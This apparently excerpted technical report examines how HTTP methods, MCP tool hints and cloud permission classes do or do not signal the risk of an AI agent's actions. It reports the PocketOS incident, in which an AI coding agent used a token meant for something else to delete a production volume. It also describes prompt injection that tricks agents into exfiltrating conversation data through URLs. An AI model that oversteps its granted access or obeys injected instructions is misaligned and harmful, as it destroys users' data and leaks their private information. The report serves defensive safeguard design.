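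Their crawler opened up to ten pages of each site in a real browser. It filled in forms with harmless made-up values, clicked some buttons and recorded the POST requests that the browser sent, including those that pages sent in the background. It avoided buttons and addresses with words that suggested a destructive action or a change to the session, and it uploaded no files. For each POST that it could convert, the software then sent two GETs. If the original request was a POST to `/search` with `q=lamp&page=2` as its content, the two would be:

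```
GET /search?q=lamp&page=2
GET /search
```

The first GET request moves the POST's parameters from the content into the query string, the part of the address after the question mark. The second GET has no parameters and serves as a baseline. Many servers return the same page, such as a general error message, whatever parameters they receive. If the baseline gets the same response as the POST, the server may have ignored the parameters, so a match between the responses to the POST and the first GET proves little.

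The software counted two responses as equivalent if they had the same status code and a structural similarity of at least 0.95. For web pages, it compared the sequence of HTML tags and ignored the text between them. This test is loose because "your message was sent" and "your message was rejected" could have the same tags. The researchers examined 30 requests that the software had judged interchangeable and 30 that it had not, and they agreed with its comparison of POST and rewritten GET every time.

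| Rewritten GET matches the POST | GET without parameters matches the POST | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1,228 (8.6%) |
| yes | yes | 1,782 (12.5%) |
| no | yes | 242 (1.7%) |
| no | no | 10,992 (77.2%) |

Only the first row counts as strong evidence. Without the baseline, the researchers would have reported 3,010 interchangeable requests, or 21% of those they replayed, instead of 8.6%.

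The 1,228 requests came from 407 sites. Those sites make up 4.1% of the 10,000 sites, 12.7% of the 3,200 where the crawler captured a POST, and 14.9% of the 2,734 where it could replay one. The true share for the pages the crawler visited is probably higher, because it avoided actions that looked risky and the software could not convert the content format of more than a quarter of the captured requests.

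These figures do not measure how often GETs cause harm. An equivalent response does not prove that anything changed on the server, and the crawler had no account, so it could not reach most of the functions where a change would matter. The largest group of interchangeable requests, 31%, looked like searches or filters. Accepting a GET for a search is proper, so it is the POST that is mislabeled. About 9% looked like authentication, but the researchers sorted requests by keywords and did not confirm what each one did.

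For agents, the result matters mainly when a safeguard depends on the method. Websites have such safeguards against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. A common defence is a secret token that the site puts in its forms and checks when a user submits them. Golinelli and colleagues tested 115 interchangeable requests that appeared to contain such a token. For seven of them, on two sites, the server refused a POST with a missing or altered token but accepted the equivalent GET. For another 78, the server accepted bad tokens with either method.

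An agent that asks for permission before every POST but never before a GET could have the same gap. An agent that uses only the endpoints in a published API description will rarely run into it, because nobody lists these accidental GETs. But many agents write their own requests, and one that tries a GET after a failed POST could carry out the same operation with a request labeled "harmless".

### Why servers accept both methods

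Golinelli and colleagues also examined how popular web frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build sites, handle HTTP methods. A server treats GET and POST alike when both reach the same code and that code reads its parameters from the same place for both.

| What the framework does | Frameworks | When a GET can replace a POST |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a script for any method and offers one variable with parameters from both the address and the content | PHP without a framework | Whenever the developer uses that variable and does not check the method |
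| Accepts any method on a general route unless the developer narrows it, and can merge some parameters | Spring MVC, ASP.NET Core | In some configurations, mostly with form-style input |
| Can merge parameters, but ties each route to the methods the developer names | Laravel, Flask, Rails, Sinatra, Gin | If the developer opens the route to both methods |
| Lets any method reach a plain view, but keeps the two sources of parameters apart | Django | If the developer reads both sources |
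| Keeps the two sources apart | Express, FastAPI, NestJS, Next.js, SvelteKit | Only through deliberate choices by the developer |

Someone who knows which framework a service runs on can therefore better guess how its GET requests behave, but a client usually can't see the framework.

Some API technologies classify operations in a way that is more useful than the HTTP method. In GraphQL, a language for querying web services, each operation is either a query, which should only read data, or a mutation, which changes it. Under the draft rules for GraphQL over HTTP, servers must accept queries sent by POST, may also accept them by GET, and must not run mutations from a GET. If a server follows these rules, a GET is a read but a POST could be either, so a labelling program should check the operation type. OData, another web API standard, separates functions, which have no side effects and use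 GET, from actions, which may have side effects and use POST.

### How many GETs change something?

No published study appears to report what share of GET requests change something that matters. The closest figure comes from *A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies*, by Compagna, Jonker and colleagues, who found that about 14% of state-changing requests used GET. They wanted to know how many such requests a browser exception leaves unprotected. Chrome and other browsers now withhold login cookies by default from most requests that one site triggers on another, but still send them when the user follows a link with a GET.

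That is the share of state-changing requests that are GETs. A risk label should be based on the share of GETs that change state, which can be very different. Suppose a log has 10,000 calls, of which 500 change state, and 70 of those 500 (14%) are GETs. With that same 14%, fewer than 1% of GETs change state if the log contains 9,000 GETs, and 7% do if it contains 1,000.

The other useful dataset comes from *Mitch*, by Calzavara, Conti and colleagues, who created accounts on 60 popular websites and labelled 6,312 requests by hand. They called a request sensitive if it caused a security-relevant change for a logged-in user that was visible in the browser, which excludes logging and tracking. Every PUT and DELETE was sensitive and every OPTIONS request was insensitive, so the researchers set those aside as trivial. Of the remaining 5,828 GETs and POSTs, 939 were sensitive, and the researchers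 trained a classifier to identify them from features of the requests.

The researchers published their data, so anyone could count the sensitive GETs, but the result would be only a rough guide for agents. The researchers deliberately clicked on things that were likely to change something and excluded images and scripts, and both choices would raise the share of GETs that are sensitive. Agents also call many interfaces built for programs, which may follow the HTTP standard more or less closely than websites do.

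### Reads that cost money

If a company-information service charges 50 cents per lookup, an agent that checks 4,000 suppliers spends $2,000 on GET requests, all correctly labelled read-only. None of MCP's four hints covers cost. Automatic retries can add to the bill, since the service may charge for each attempt.

In 2005, Google made an exception for requests to ad links, one kind of GET that can incur a charge. A participant in a WebmasterWorld (2005) forum discussion quoted the accelerator's help page as saying "We do not prefetch ads" and asked how Google could tell an ad from any other link. Agents face the same difficulty, because the HTTP method doesn't show a price and the address usually doesn't either.

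Even free reads use server resources. *Google Web Accelerator and the dangers of prefetching*, a developer's blog post, describes a visitor who reads two pages while the accelerator downloads 80, about 3.2 megabytes in all. Gruber (2005) compared this to ordering one of everything from a take-out menu and then deciding what to eat. This kind of usage depends on how many requests the agent sends, so a labeller can learn almost nothing about it from a single request. A spending or rate limit handles it better than a label does.

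### Addresses that carry information out

A client fetches a page by sending the page's address to the server, so the server receives any private information the address contains. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this with prompt injection. The attacker tricks the agent into requesting an address on the attacker's site that includes something from the user's conversation, then reads it in the site's logs. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background, for example when the agent loads an image.

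This GET meets the definitions of a safe request and a read-only tool because it need not change anything on the server except its log. Moving the data into the body of a QUERY request keeps it out of most URL logs but still delivers it to whoever runs the server.

Private information can also leak without an attacker. *Information exposure through query strings in url*, by the software security non-profit OWASP, lists places where the parameters in an address can end up: server logs, browser history, the browser's cache, and the header that shows the next site where a visitor came from. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this. Rewriting a POST as a GET can therefore expose the contents of a form, even if the server does the same thing with them, because they become part of the address.

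In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks in about 6.1 million addresses from public collections, including web archives and services that scan links for malware. Mail providers and company security gateways often forward suspicious links automatically to these scanning services, which often leave them visible in public reports. The researchers' software flagged 12,331 potential exposures, including 26 live password-reset links and 12 active sessions for signing documents. When they checked samples by hand, 10% to 15% were false alarms in most categories. Many of their searches were chosen to find risky addresses, so the rate of roughly one exposure per 500 addresses can't be generalized to the whole web. The study does show that an address an agent sends to one recipient can later become public.

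A GET request can occasionally disclose information just by being made. Levine and Herkula note that a sender can check whether an email address is in use by putting an image link in a message and watching whether the recipient's software fetches it. An agent that opens the message and loads its images confirms that the address is in use, without adding any information of its own.

Since the method can't show any of this, OpenAI checks the address instead. ChatGPT may fetch an address automatically if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise it looks for another source or warns the user. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere and partly because people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them. According to OpenAI's *Designing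 agents to resist prompt injection*, the system is designed to detect when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, and it then either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

The public-address test suits web pages better than APIs. The address of a customer's record should never be public, so an agent that applied the test to its API calls would ask about nearly every lookup. For those calls, it is more useful to check who runs the server and whether the data in the request came from there. For example, sending a shop's order number to a translation service discloses new information, while sending it back to the shop does not.

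### How far "GET means harmless" holds

The rule is fairly good at predicting whether a request changes something. Crawlers, link scanners and browsers all assume that GET is safe, so a developer who puts a deletion behind a public GET link is likely to find out quickly. The rule is weakest where such software doesn't reach, in internal tools and old applications behind a login. There a labelling program should at least look for words such as "delete", "approve" or "logout" in the path and send those endpoints to a person for review. Golinelli and colleagues used a similar keyword filter to keep their crawler from causing problems. Such a filter will miss a deletion whose path doesn't contain one of these words, and it will flag a page that only lists deleted files.

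A GET label doesn't show that a request is free or keeps data private. A GET request can incur a charge or send customer data in its URL and still comply with the HTTP standard, so stricter compliance by servers would not make the label more accurate on either point. The label should therefore mean only "no change requested", with separate fields for what the call costs and where its data goes.

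## What do POST, PUT and DELETE say about whether an action can be undone?

When a request is meant to change something, the user mostly wants to know whether anyone can undo the change. HTTP has no property for this. The closest is idempotence, which identifies requests that a client can safely repeat, but people can easily mistake "safe to repeat" for "safe".

### Repeating an action and undoing it

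Here *s* is again the server's state and *f* is the requested change. The request is idempotent if making it twice leaves the server in the same state as making it once, so *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*). The change is reversible from state *s* if an available action *g* restores that state, so *g*(*f*(*s*)) = *s*. "Available" means that the agent or its user has the permission and time to carry out *g*, at a cost they can accept.

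All four combinations occur, and Gmail's programming interface has an example of each. The paths here leave out the part that identifies the account.

| | The user can undo it | The user cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Change the display language after noting the old one: `PUT /settings/language` | Delete a message permanently: `DELETE /messages/{id}` |
| Not idempotent | Create a draft: `POST /drafts` | Send a message: `POST /messages/send` |

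Like a sent message, a payment is hard to undo, because getting the money back usually depends on the seller. Copes points out in *Safe and idempotent methods* that repeating a purchase request might also create two orders. Creating a draft and sending a message are both POSTs, so a label based on the method can't distinguish an action that takes a second to reverse from one that nobody can reverse.

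The agent would remove an unwanted draft with a DELETE. RFC 9110 mentions using DELETE to undo an earlier PUT or POST that created something. A rule that treats every DELETE as irreversible damage will therefore also flag an agent that is removing something it created.

Some tool authors already label destructiveness and idempotence separately. Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, from the documentation of a toolkit for building MCP servers, has a `delete-user` tool with both destructiveHint and idempotentHint set to true. The comment beside the second hint is correct that deleting the same user twice has no additional effect, but the first call still deletes the user.

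Idempotence is, if anything, a weak sign that undoing an action takes preparation, because undoing an idempotent change, such as a replacement, always requires a record of the old state from before the change. Some non-idempotent changes can be undone without one. If a request adds ten to a stock count, subtracting ten restores the count, whatever it was. According to RFC 9110, when a POST creates something, the server should respond with the new item's address, which the agent can use to delete it.

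### Retrying after a timeout

Idempotence helps an agent decide whether to retry a request, which is a separate question from whether the action can be undone. Suppose an agent sends a POST to place an order and the connection breaks before the response arrives. The server may have created the order or never received the request. Retrying could place the order twice, but if the request never arrived, the customer gets no order unless the agent retries.

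If the lost request was a DELETE, the agent can send it again, but the response may be different. In MDN's example, the first DELETE returns the status code 200 (success) and later ones return 404 (not found). An agent that treats the 404 as a failure could report that it did not delete the file, although its first request deleted it.

Before retrying a request that isn't idempotent, the agent can check what happened the first time, for example by listing recent orders. RFC 9110 describes a similar approach for version control software, which might check the current revision after a failed connection, repair any partly applied changes and then retry.

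A service can also make an operation safe to repeat. Smithy is AWS's language for describing service interfaces, and its *Behavior traits* defines a marker, `idempotencyToken`, for an input field that holds a unique identifier. If the same identifier arrives twice within a period the service chooses, the service discards the duplicate. Such a token makes a payment request safe to retry, but it doesn't make the payment any easier to reverse.

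An idempotency token may not stop an agent from repeating an action. Smithy allows the client library to fill in the token when the caller doesn't supply one. The library can reuse that token when it resends a failed request, so the service will recognise the duplicate. But if the agent sees an error and makes a new tool call, the library may generate a new token, and the service will then treat a retried payment as a second payment.

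Repeating an idempotent request can also have an effect if someone else acts between the two requests. If an agent sets a price to $20, a colleague corrects it to $25 and the agent then retries, the price goes back to $20.

So a "safe to retry" label is worth keeping, but in its own field. An agent can use it to decide what to do after an error, but shouldn't use it to decide whether to ask permission for the first attempt.

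### Overwriting

A PUT replaces whatever is at an address with the content of the request. Suppose the shop has this customer record:

```
{"name": "Ada Park", "email": "ada@old.example", "phone": "555-0142"}
```

An agent that wants to correct the email address sends:

```
PUT /customers/17
{"name": "Ada Park", "email": "ada@new.example"}
```

If the server follows the standard, the new record has no phone number. The agent meant to change only the email address, but it also deleted the phone number by using PUT, which people tend to think of as "update". A PATCH would have kept the phone number but still replaced the old email address.

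The shop can undo either change if its system keeps earlier versions. RFC 9110 gives the example of an article with one address for the current version and a separate address for each version. A PUT to the current version's address may add a new version as well as replace the current text. The request looks the same whether or not the server keeps versions, so the method doesn't show whether the change can be undone.

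Whether a PUT can be undone can depend on whether the agent read the record earlier in the same run and kept a copy. Someone labelling logged runs could check whether a GET of the same address came before the PUT and returned every field that the PUT changed. This check has gaps because some interfaces accept values that they never return, such as passwords, and the copy may exist only in the agent's working text, which can disappear when the run ends. Writing the old value back also doesn't reverse what happened in the meantime, such as orders that customers placed while a price was wrong.

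Under the HTTP standard, a server must answer a PUT with 201 if it created something new, and with 200 or 204 if it replaced something that already existed. On servers that follow this rule, a labeller can use the logged status code to tell creations from overwrites. The agent doesn't have the status code when it decides whether to ask, but it could send a GET first to see whether anything is there.

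HTTP also has a way to stop an agent from overwriting a colleague's edit that the agent hasn't seen. Many servers attach a version marker, called an ETag, to each response. The client can send the marker back with its PUT and ask the server to refuse the change if the record's marker has changed. This check doesn't preserve the value that the agent replaces on purpose.

### Soft deletion

Many services hide a deleted item or move it to a bin, and erase it later or when someone empties the bin. Programmers call this soft deletion. It is compatible with the DELETE method, which only removes the connection between an address and what it currently leads to. RFC 9110 compares DELETE to the Unix command `rm` for this reason.

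Two large services use the methods in opposite ways:

| | Move to the bin | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in Gmail | `POST /messages/{id}/trash` | `DELETE /messages/{id}` |
| Files in Microsoft OneDrive | `DELETE /items/{id}` | `POST /items/{id}/permanentDelete` |

The generator rmcp-openapi marks every DELETE as destructive and every POST as not destructive. These labels happen to suit Gmail, but for OneDrive they would flag the deletion that the user can reverse (a DELETE) and miss the one that the user can't (a POST).

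The server's response rarely helps either. A server can return 204 whether it has erased the item or moved it to a bin. A 404 from a later GET shows only that nothing is at that address any more. A 202 means the server has accepted the deletion but not yet carried it out, though there may be no way to cancel it. To label a DELETE correctly, somebody has to read the service's documentation or delete a test item and try to restore it.

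### When almost every request is a POST

With some interfaces, the method gives almost no information about the action. GraphQL clients commonly send every operation to one address by POST and put the instruction in the request body. Remote procedure calls, in which a program runs a named function on another machine, often work similarly. gRPC, a widely used system for such calls, always uses POST under its protocol description. The sample request in that description goes to `/google.pubsub.v2.PublisherService/CreateTopic`, where the word "Create" is more informative than the method.

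A POST request can specify a different method in a header. According to Google Cloud's *HTTP guidelines*, a client can get around a limitation on GET requests by sending a POST with the header `X-HTTP-Method-Override: GET`, and the same approach works for DELETE. A program that labels calls from a log should check for this header before relying on the method.

Searches with long lists of conditions are often sent as POSTs too. The QUERY method should eventually make them recognisable, but InfoQ expects adoption to take years. A widely used Rust HTTP library has merged support, while projects such as .NET and Quarkus are still tracking it. A server can indicate that it supports QUERY with the Accept-Query response header, according to Reschke and colleagues. But that header doesn't show that a POST to the same address is also a search.

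These interfaces often have their own markers, which a labelling program can use instead of the method:

| Where the marker is | What the author can declare | If the author declares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GraphQL operation | query or mutation | The operation counts as a query |
| Smithy description | readonly or idempotent | Clients should assume that a retry is unsafe, apart from certain errors |
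| Protocol Buffers description, commonly used with gRPC | NO_SIDE_EFFECTS or IDEMPOTENT | The value is IDEMPOTENCY_UNKNOWN |

All three can separate reading from changing, which is more than a POST does. None of them covers reversibility.

GraphQL's division is the most useful for labelling because the operation type is part of the request. Apollo's MCP server uses it to set hints. According to a changelog reproduced by Glama (2025), the version of 10 December 2025 sets destructiveHint to false for queries and to true for every mutation. This rule avoids labelling searches as destructive or deletions as safe. But like emcee's rule for POST, it labels actions that only create something, such as a draft, as destructive. That may be acceptable for a company that wants a person to see every change, but a model trained on these labels would learn to treat drafting an email and deleting a mailbox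 as the same kind of action.

One GraphQL request can also contain several mutations. GitLab's *MCP GraphQL Integration* describes a design for agent tools that can combine mutations this way, which the server runs one after another. A label for the whole call has to reflect its riskiest mutation. GitLab's design loads the operations from files that are checked at build time, so a person could read and label them before any agent runs them. If an agent writes its own GraphQL, a program would instead have to parse each request, extract the name of every mutation and look it up in a list.

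Interface designers add the markers in Smithy and Protocol Buffers mainly for retries and caching. Smithy's own example of an idempotent operation is called `DeleteSomething`, so the marker shouldn't be taken as a sign that an operation is harmless. Smithy also doesn't allow `readonly` and `idempotent` on the same operation, even though every readonly operation is idempotent by definition. A script that looks only for `idempotent` will therefore wrongly label reads as unsafe to retry.

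For gRPC, the marker is an option called `idempotency_level`. Protocol Buffers' *IdempotencyLevel* describes IDEMPOTENT as "idempotent, but may have side effects". It also allows software that sends calls over HTTP to use GET for methods without side effects and PUT for idempotent ones, instead of the default POST. According to *Get Requests and Caching*, Connect, a system similar to gRPC, sends a call as a GET only if the API's author has marked the method NO_SIDE_EFFECTS and the client has turned the feature on. Otherwise it uses POST. A GET in Connect therefore means that the author deliberately marked the method as having no side effects, but a POST may still be a read that nobody has marked.

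Authors have little reason to mark anything else. *Introducing Cacheable RPCs in Connect*, by Buf, the company behind Connect, uses an imaginary pet store with three methods as an example. GetPet has the marker so that caches can store its responses. PutPet and DeletePet have none, although both sound idempotent. A missing marker defaults to IDEMPOTENCY_UNKNOWN, as Protocol Buffers' Java reference also shows, so a dataset should record these two methods as unknown. Recording them as "not idempotent" would make a claim about the service that its author never made.

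### The deleted database at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, quoted in PC Gamer, said the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it hit a credentials problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider, using an API token it had found that was meant for something else. Crane said this all took nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

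Railway's side of the story comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. It includes the request, which was a POST to Railway's GraphQL address with this content, shortened here:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the request but disagree about the backups. Crane said the call also deleted all the volume-level backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway has since recovered all the customer's data. Both companies had a reputation to protect, but the recovery suggests at least one usable copy survived.

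This call uses POST, as would a request that only lists volumes. A generator that treats POST as creation would label the call not destructive, while Apollo's rule would correctly label it destructive, along with every other mutation at Railway. The name `volumeDelete` is the best clue in the request, but it doesn't show whether the volume holds a production database or leftover test files. Abdelwahab observes that people know the difference between production and staging "even when the API treats them the same".

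Even a correct label on Railway's endpoint might not have helped. The agent sent the request with `curl`, a general command for contacting any web address, rather than through a tool made for Railway. If Cursor had relied on tool labels, the relevant one would have been the label for running commands, which is the same for harmless and destructive commands. To catch the deletion, a safeguard would have had to read the command, recognise Railway's address and parse the GraphQL inside it.

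Whether the deletion was reversible depends on who was trying to reverse it. Railway's API deleted volumes immediately and offered no undo, so neither the agent nor Crane had an action *g* to call, but Railway's staff evidently did. If Crane had deleted the same volume from the dashboard, he would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. A labeller who had tested the dashboard would have marked volume deletion as reversible, which would have been wrong for the API.

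Railway has since changed the API so that all deletions wait 48 hours there too. An agent could now send the same request, with the same method and mutation, and the user could undo it. A reversibility label for `volumeDelete` therefore needs a date, and labels made before the change need rechecking. Abdelwahab writes that the problem "can't happen moving forward", which is too strong, because the delay helps only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the user can no longer undo the deletion.

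## How do cloud providers classify permissions, and how have agent tools used the classes?

The agent at PocketOS sent the deletion request as a POST, using a general-purpose command, so neither the HTTP method nor a tool label showed what the request would do. Cloud permissions are another source of labels for such requests. A cloud provider has to determine which permissions a request needs before carrying it out, whatever program sent it, and AWS publishes its classification of those permissions in machine-readable files.

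### Four properties in AWS's service reference

AWS's service reference is a collection of JSON files, one for each service. Each file lists the service's permissions, which AWS calls "actions", and many also list the API calls, or "operations", that use them. On 26 June 2025, AWS (2025) added "action properties", four true-or-false values for each permission: IsList, IsWrite, IsPermissionManagement and IsTaggingOnly. They correspond to the List, Write, Permissions management and Tagging access levels.

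There is no property for reading, so a plain read such as s3:GetObject has all four values set to false. Many programs also treat a missing value as false. A labelling script that does this would label a permission as a read if its properties were missing from the file, even if the permission allowed deletions. The script should check that all four values are present before labelling a permission as a read.

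More than one property can be true. In AWS's table of S3 operations, every permission classed as Permissions management or Tagging is also classed as Write. A script that checks IsWrite first would therefore give the same label to changing a bucket's access policy and uploading a file. To reduce the four values to one level without losing that distinction, a script can check them in this order:

1. If IsPermissionManagement is true, the level is Permissions management.
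2. If IsTaggingOnly is true, it is Tagging.
3. If IsWrite is true, it is Write.
4. If IsList is true, it is List.
5. If all four are false, it is Read.

On 4 November 2025, AWS (2025) added the list of operations and the permissions each one uses. Without this list, a labeller might look for a permission with the same name as the operation. This often works, but it fails for operations such as DeleteBucketLifecycle and DeleteObjects.

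The verb at the start of an operation's name is an even rougher guide. Read-only operations usually start with Describe, Get or List, but AWS keeps a table of exceptions. A rule based on those three verbs would wrongly flag SearchAddressBooks and ResolveRoom, two of the exceptions in Alexa for Business, as changes. The verb doesn't determine the access level either. ListTagsForResource is classed as List in S3 but as Read in AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Elastic VMware Service*.

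### From an agent's command to a label

Suppose the agent in the storage clean-up task deletes files in bulk with the AWS CLI, the company's command-line program:

```
aws s3api delete-objects --bucket old-logs --delete file://files.json
```

A program can label this command as follows:

1. Identify the operation. `delete-objects` is the command-line spelling of DeleteObjects. If the agent had written Python instead, the program could have matched the method name, since the reference gives those too.
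2. Find the service's file. The names don't always match. For example, AWS's Python library calls one monitoring service `amp`, but its permissions start with `aps`. AWS publishes a separate file that links the two sets of names.
3. Look up the operation's permissions. DeleteObjects has three: s3:DeleteObject, s3:DeleteObjectVersion and s3:BypassGovernanceRetention.
4. Look up the level of each permission. The first two are Write. The third is both Permissions management and Write, because it lets the holder override a setting that protects files from deletion. Some operations also use permissions from other services, so the program may need to open several files.
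5. Combine the levels into one label.

The last step is the hardest because AWS lists every permission an operation may use, including those a particular request doesn't need. For example, AWS lists eight permissions for CopyObject, but a simple copy needs only two. Most of the other six are needed only if the request also does something else, such as adding tags or changing who can open the copy.

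The table compares three ways to combine AWS's access levels. The order from lowest to highest is List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. AWS doesn't rank the levels, so this order is a judgement about risk.

| Request | Highest level of any listed permission | Level of the permission with the same name | Highest level this request needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file (GetObject) | Read | Read | Read |
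| Upload a file (PutObject) | Permissions management | Write | Write |
| Upload a file and make it public (PutObject) | Permissions management | Write | Permissions management |
| Delete files in bulk (DeleteObjects) | Permissions management | no such permission | Write |
| Delete a bucket's access policy (DeleteBucketPolicy) | Permissions management | Permissions management | Permissions management |

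Taking the highest listed level produces many false alarms. A model trained on those labels would rate uploading a photo as being as serious as changing who can access a bucket. Matching by name corrects this for ordinary uploads, but it gives an upload that makes a customer list public the same label as those ordinary uploads.

The last column is the most accurate, but it takes more work because somebody has to record which arguments require which permissions, such as `--acl public-read` for a public upload. A labeller with little time could compute the first two columns automatically and review only the operations where those columns differ. Some services would need almost no review. In Elastic VMware Service, for example, only one of the 22 operations lists more than one permission, and both of its permissions include the Write level.

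The mapping also has gaps. Some services don't have one yet, and AWS notes that a missing mapping doesn't mean a service has no operations. When one service calls another on the user's behalf, the mapping leaves out the permissions for the second call. AWS warns that changes can take up to 24 hours to appear in the reference. A labelling program should record "unknown" when it finds no entry, so that a person or a stricter rule can decide.

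Some commands don't correspond to a single operation. For example, `aws s3 sync` compares a folder with a bucket, then makes as many API calls as needed to bring the destination up to date. A labeller has to classify such commands by hand or log the individual API calls they make.

### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, puts the class at the end of the permission's name. For example, the permission to delete a storage container ends in `containers/delete`. The four endings, `read`, `write`, `delete` and `action`, roughly follow the HTTP methods: GET for `read`, PUT and PATCH for `write`, DELETE for `delete` and POST for `action`.

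Google Cloud's permission names also end in a verb, as in `storage.objects.delete`, but the verbs don't come from a short fixed list. For its audit logs, Google sorts operations into four classes by whether they read or write and whether they concern data or administration (such as a resource's settings). Google always logs administrative writes, but customers have to switch on most of the other logs.

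| Action | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a stored file | Read | read | DATA_READ |
| Delete a stored file | Write | delete | DATA_WRITE |
| Delete the container that holds the files | Write | delete | ADMIN_WRITE |
| Give somebody access | Permissions management, usually with Write | write | ADMIN_WRITE |
| Restart a virtual machine | Write | action | ADMIN_WRITE |

Of the three providers, only Azure has a class for deletion, and only AWS has one for changing permissions. In Azure, giving somebody access is a `write` on a role assignment, so a labeller has to read the rest of the permission's name to tell it from an ordinary edit. Google's distinction between data and administration is useful because it separates deleting a file from deleting the bucket, while AWS and Azure put both deletions in the same class.

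Azure's `delete` class, like the HTTP `DELETE` method, doesn't reliably identify permanent deletions. Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys, keeps a deleted vault for a while so that the customer can recover it. The permission for that deletion ends in `delete`, but the permission to purge the vault permanently ends in `purge/action`, which puts it in the same class as restarting a virtual machine. A labeller who treated only `delete` as destructive would flag the recoverable deletion and miss the permanent one, as with files in OneDrive.

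### Two settings in the AWS API MCP Server

An AWS tool for agents already uses access levels as risk labels. The AWS API MCP Server, released as version 1.0.0 on 1 October 2025 (AWS, 2025), lets an agent run AWS CLI commands on the user's behalf. Its main tool, `call_aws`, takes a whole command, so an agent uses the same tool to list buckets and to delete them. MCP's hints describe a tool as a whole and can't be used to distinguish these calls, so the server has to classify each command when it arrives.

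AWS provides two settings that depend on this classification, both off by default:

| Setting | What the server does when it is on |
|---|---|
| READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY | Runs read-only operations and refuses all others |
| REQUIRE_MUTATION_CONSENT | Asks the user before running any operation that is not read-only |

The consent setting works only with clients that support elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a server send the user a question through the client.

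In the storage clean-up task, the first setting would let the agent list the buckets, read their tags and open a file, but not tag or delete anything. The second would let it do the whole job, with a prompt before each change. Tagging a bucket as due for deletion would trigger a prompt, just as deleting the files would, even though a tag is trivial to reverse.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about what counts as read-only. According to the table of settings, the server allows only operations whose published access level "is not Write". A later passage says the server checks each command against "a list of known read-only actions" and runs it only if it is on the list. Both passages also appear in an older copy of the documentation.

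Read literally, "not Write" would allow operations in the Permissions management class, so an agent in read-only mode could make a private bucket public. In S3, this depends on how the server checks levels. PutBucketPolicy has the levels "Permissions management, Write", so the server will allow it if it blocks only operations whose level is exactly "Write". If the server instead blocks any operation that has Write among its levels, it will block PutBucketPolicy and every other S3 operation that changes permissions. That check may still miss such operations in other services, because AWS's definitions don't require a permission in the Permissions management class to have the Write level too.

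The later passage describes a stricter rule, under which the server also refuses any command it doesn't recognise. That passage is probably the more reliable one, since it explains how the server handles a command, and AWS also advertises the mode as disabling "all mutating operations". But the documentation doesn't explain how AWS compiles the list. If the list contains every permission with IsWrite set to false, both passages are accurate, and the list would include any permission that changes access without being marked as Write. An administrator who plans to rely on the setting could test it by having the agent try to change the access policy of an empty bucket.

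"Read-only" also describes only a command's effect on the user's AWS account. A command that downloads a file counts as a read at AWS, but it can overwrite a file on the user's computer, and AWS warns that the server does this without confirmation. By default, the server limits the file paths in a command to one working folder, but this limit doesn't cover other files that those files refer to. AWS warns that some read-only operations return credentials, and it recommends using the account's permissions as the main safeguard. For an agent that only needs to read data, that means giving the server a role with AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy.

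Users can also override the classification for individual commands with a policy file, which can list commands the server must never run and commands that need the user's consent. The server matches these names exactly, without wildcards. AWS's sample file requires consent for `aws s3api delete-object`, which deletes one file, but doesn't list `delete-objects`, which can delete up to a thousand at once. Someone who copied the sample and left REQUIRE_MUTATION_CONSENT off would get a consent prompt for `delete-object` but not for `delete-objects`. This is a good argument for access levels, even though they are coarse, because AWS has already put both deletions in the Write class and users don't have to list each command themselves.

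### Separate rules for agents in the managed server

AWS now tells users of the AWS API MCP Server to move to its successor, the AWS MCP Server, which AWS runs itself. AWS previewed the new server at its re:Invent conference in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to InfoQ's *AWS MCP Server Reaches GA with Full API Coverage and IAM-Based Governance* (2026). AWS says the new server's own version of `call_aws` can run any of more than 15,000 operations.

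The main change for risk labels is where the restrictions apply. AWS accounts already have a system for permissions, called Identity and Access Management (IAM), and its policies can contain conditions. When a request goes through the managed server, the server adds two pieces of information that a condition can check, which AWS calls condition keys. AWS describes them as follows:

| Condition key | Value |
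|---|---|
| aws:ViaAWSMCPService | true if the request came through one of AWS's managed MCP servers |
| aws:CalledViaAWSMCP | The name of that server, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com` |

The server forwards the request to the service, such as S3, which checks it against the user's policies. A company can therefore let an employee delete files but refuse the same request when the employee's agent sends it. This policy statement limits the agent to the first three steps of the storage clean-up, plus listing the files in a bucket:

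```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "NotAction": [
    "s3:ListAllMyBuckets",
    "s3:GetBucketTagging",
    "s3:ListBucket",
    "s3:GetObject"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"Bool": {"aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"}}
}
```

`NotAction` means "everything except these permissions". The agent can look for unused storage and report what it finds. The employee can then delete the files directly, because a direct request doesn't include the key and so the denial doesn't apply.

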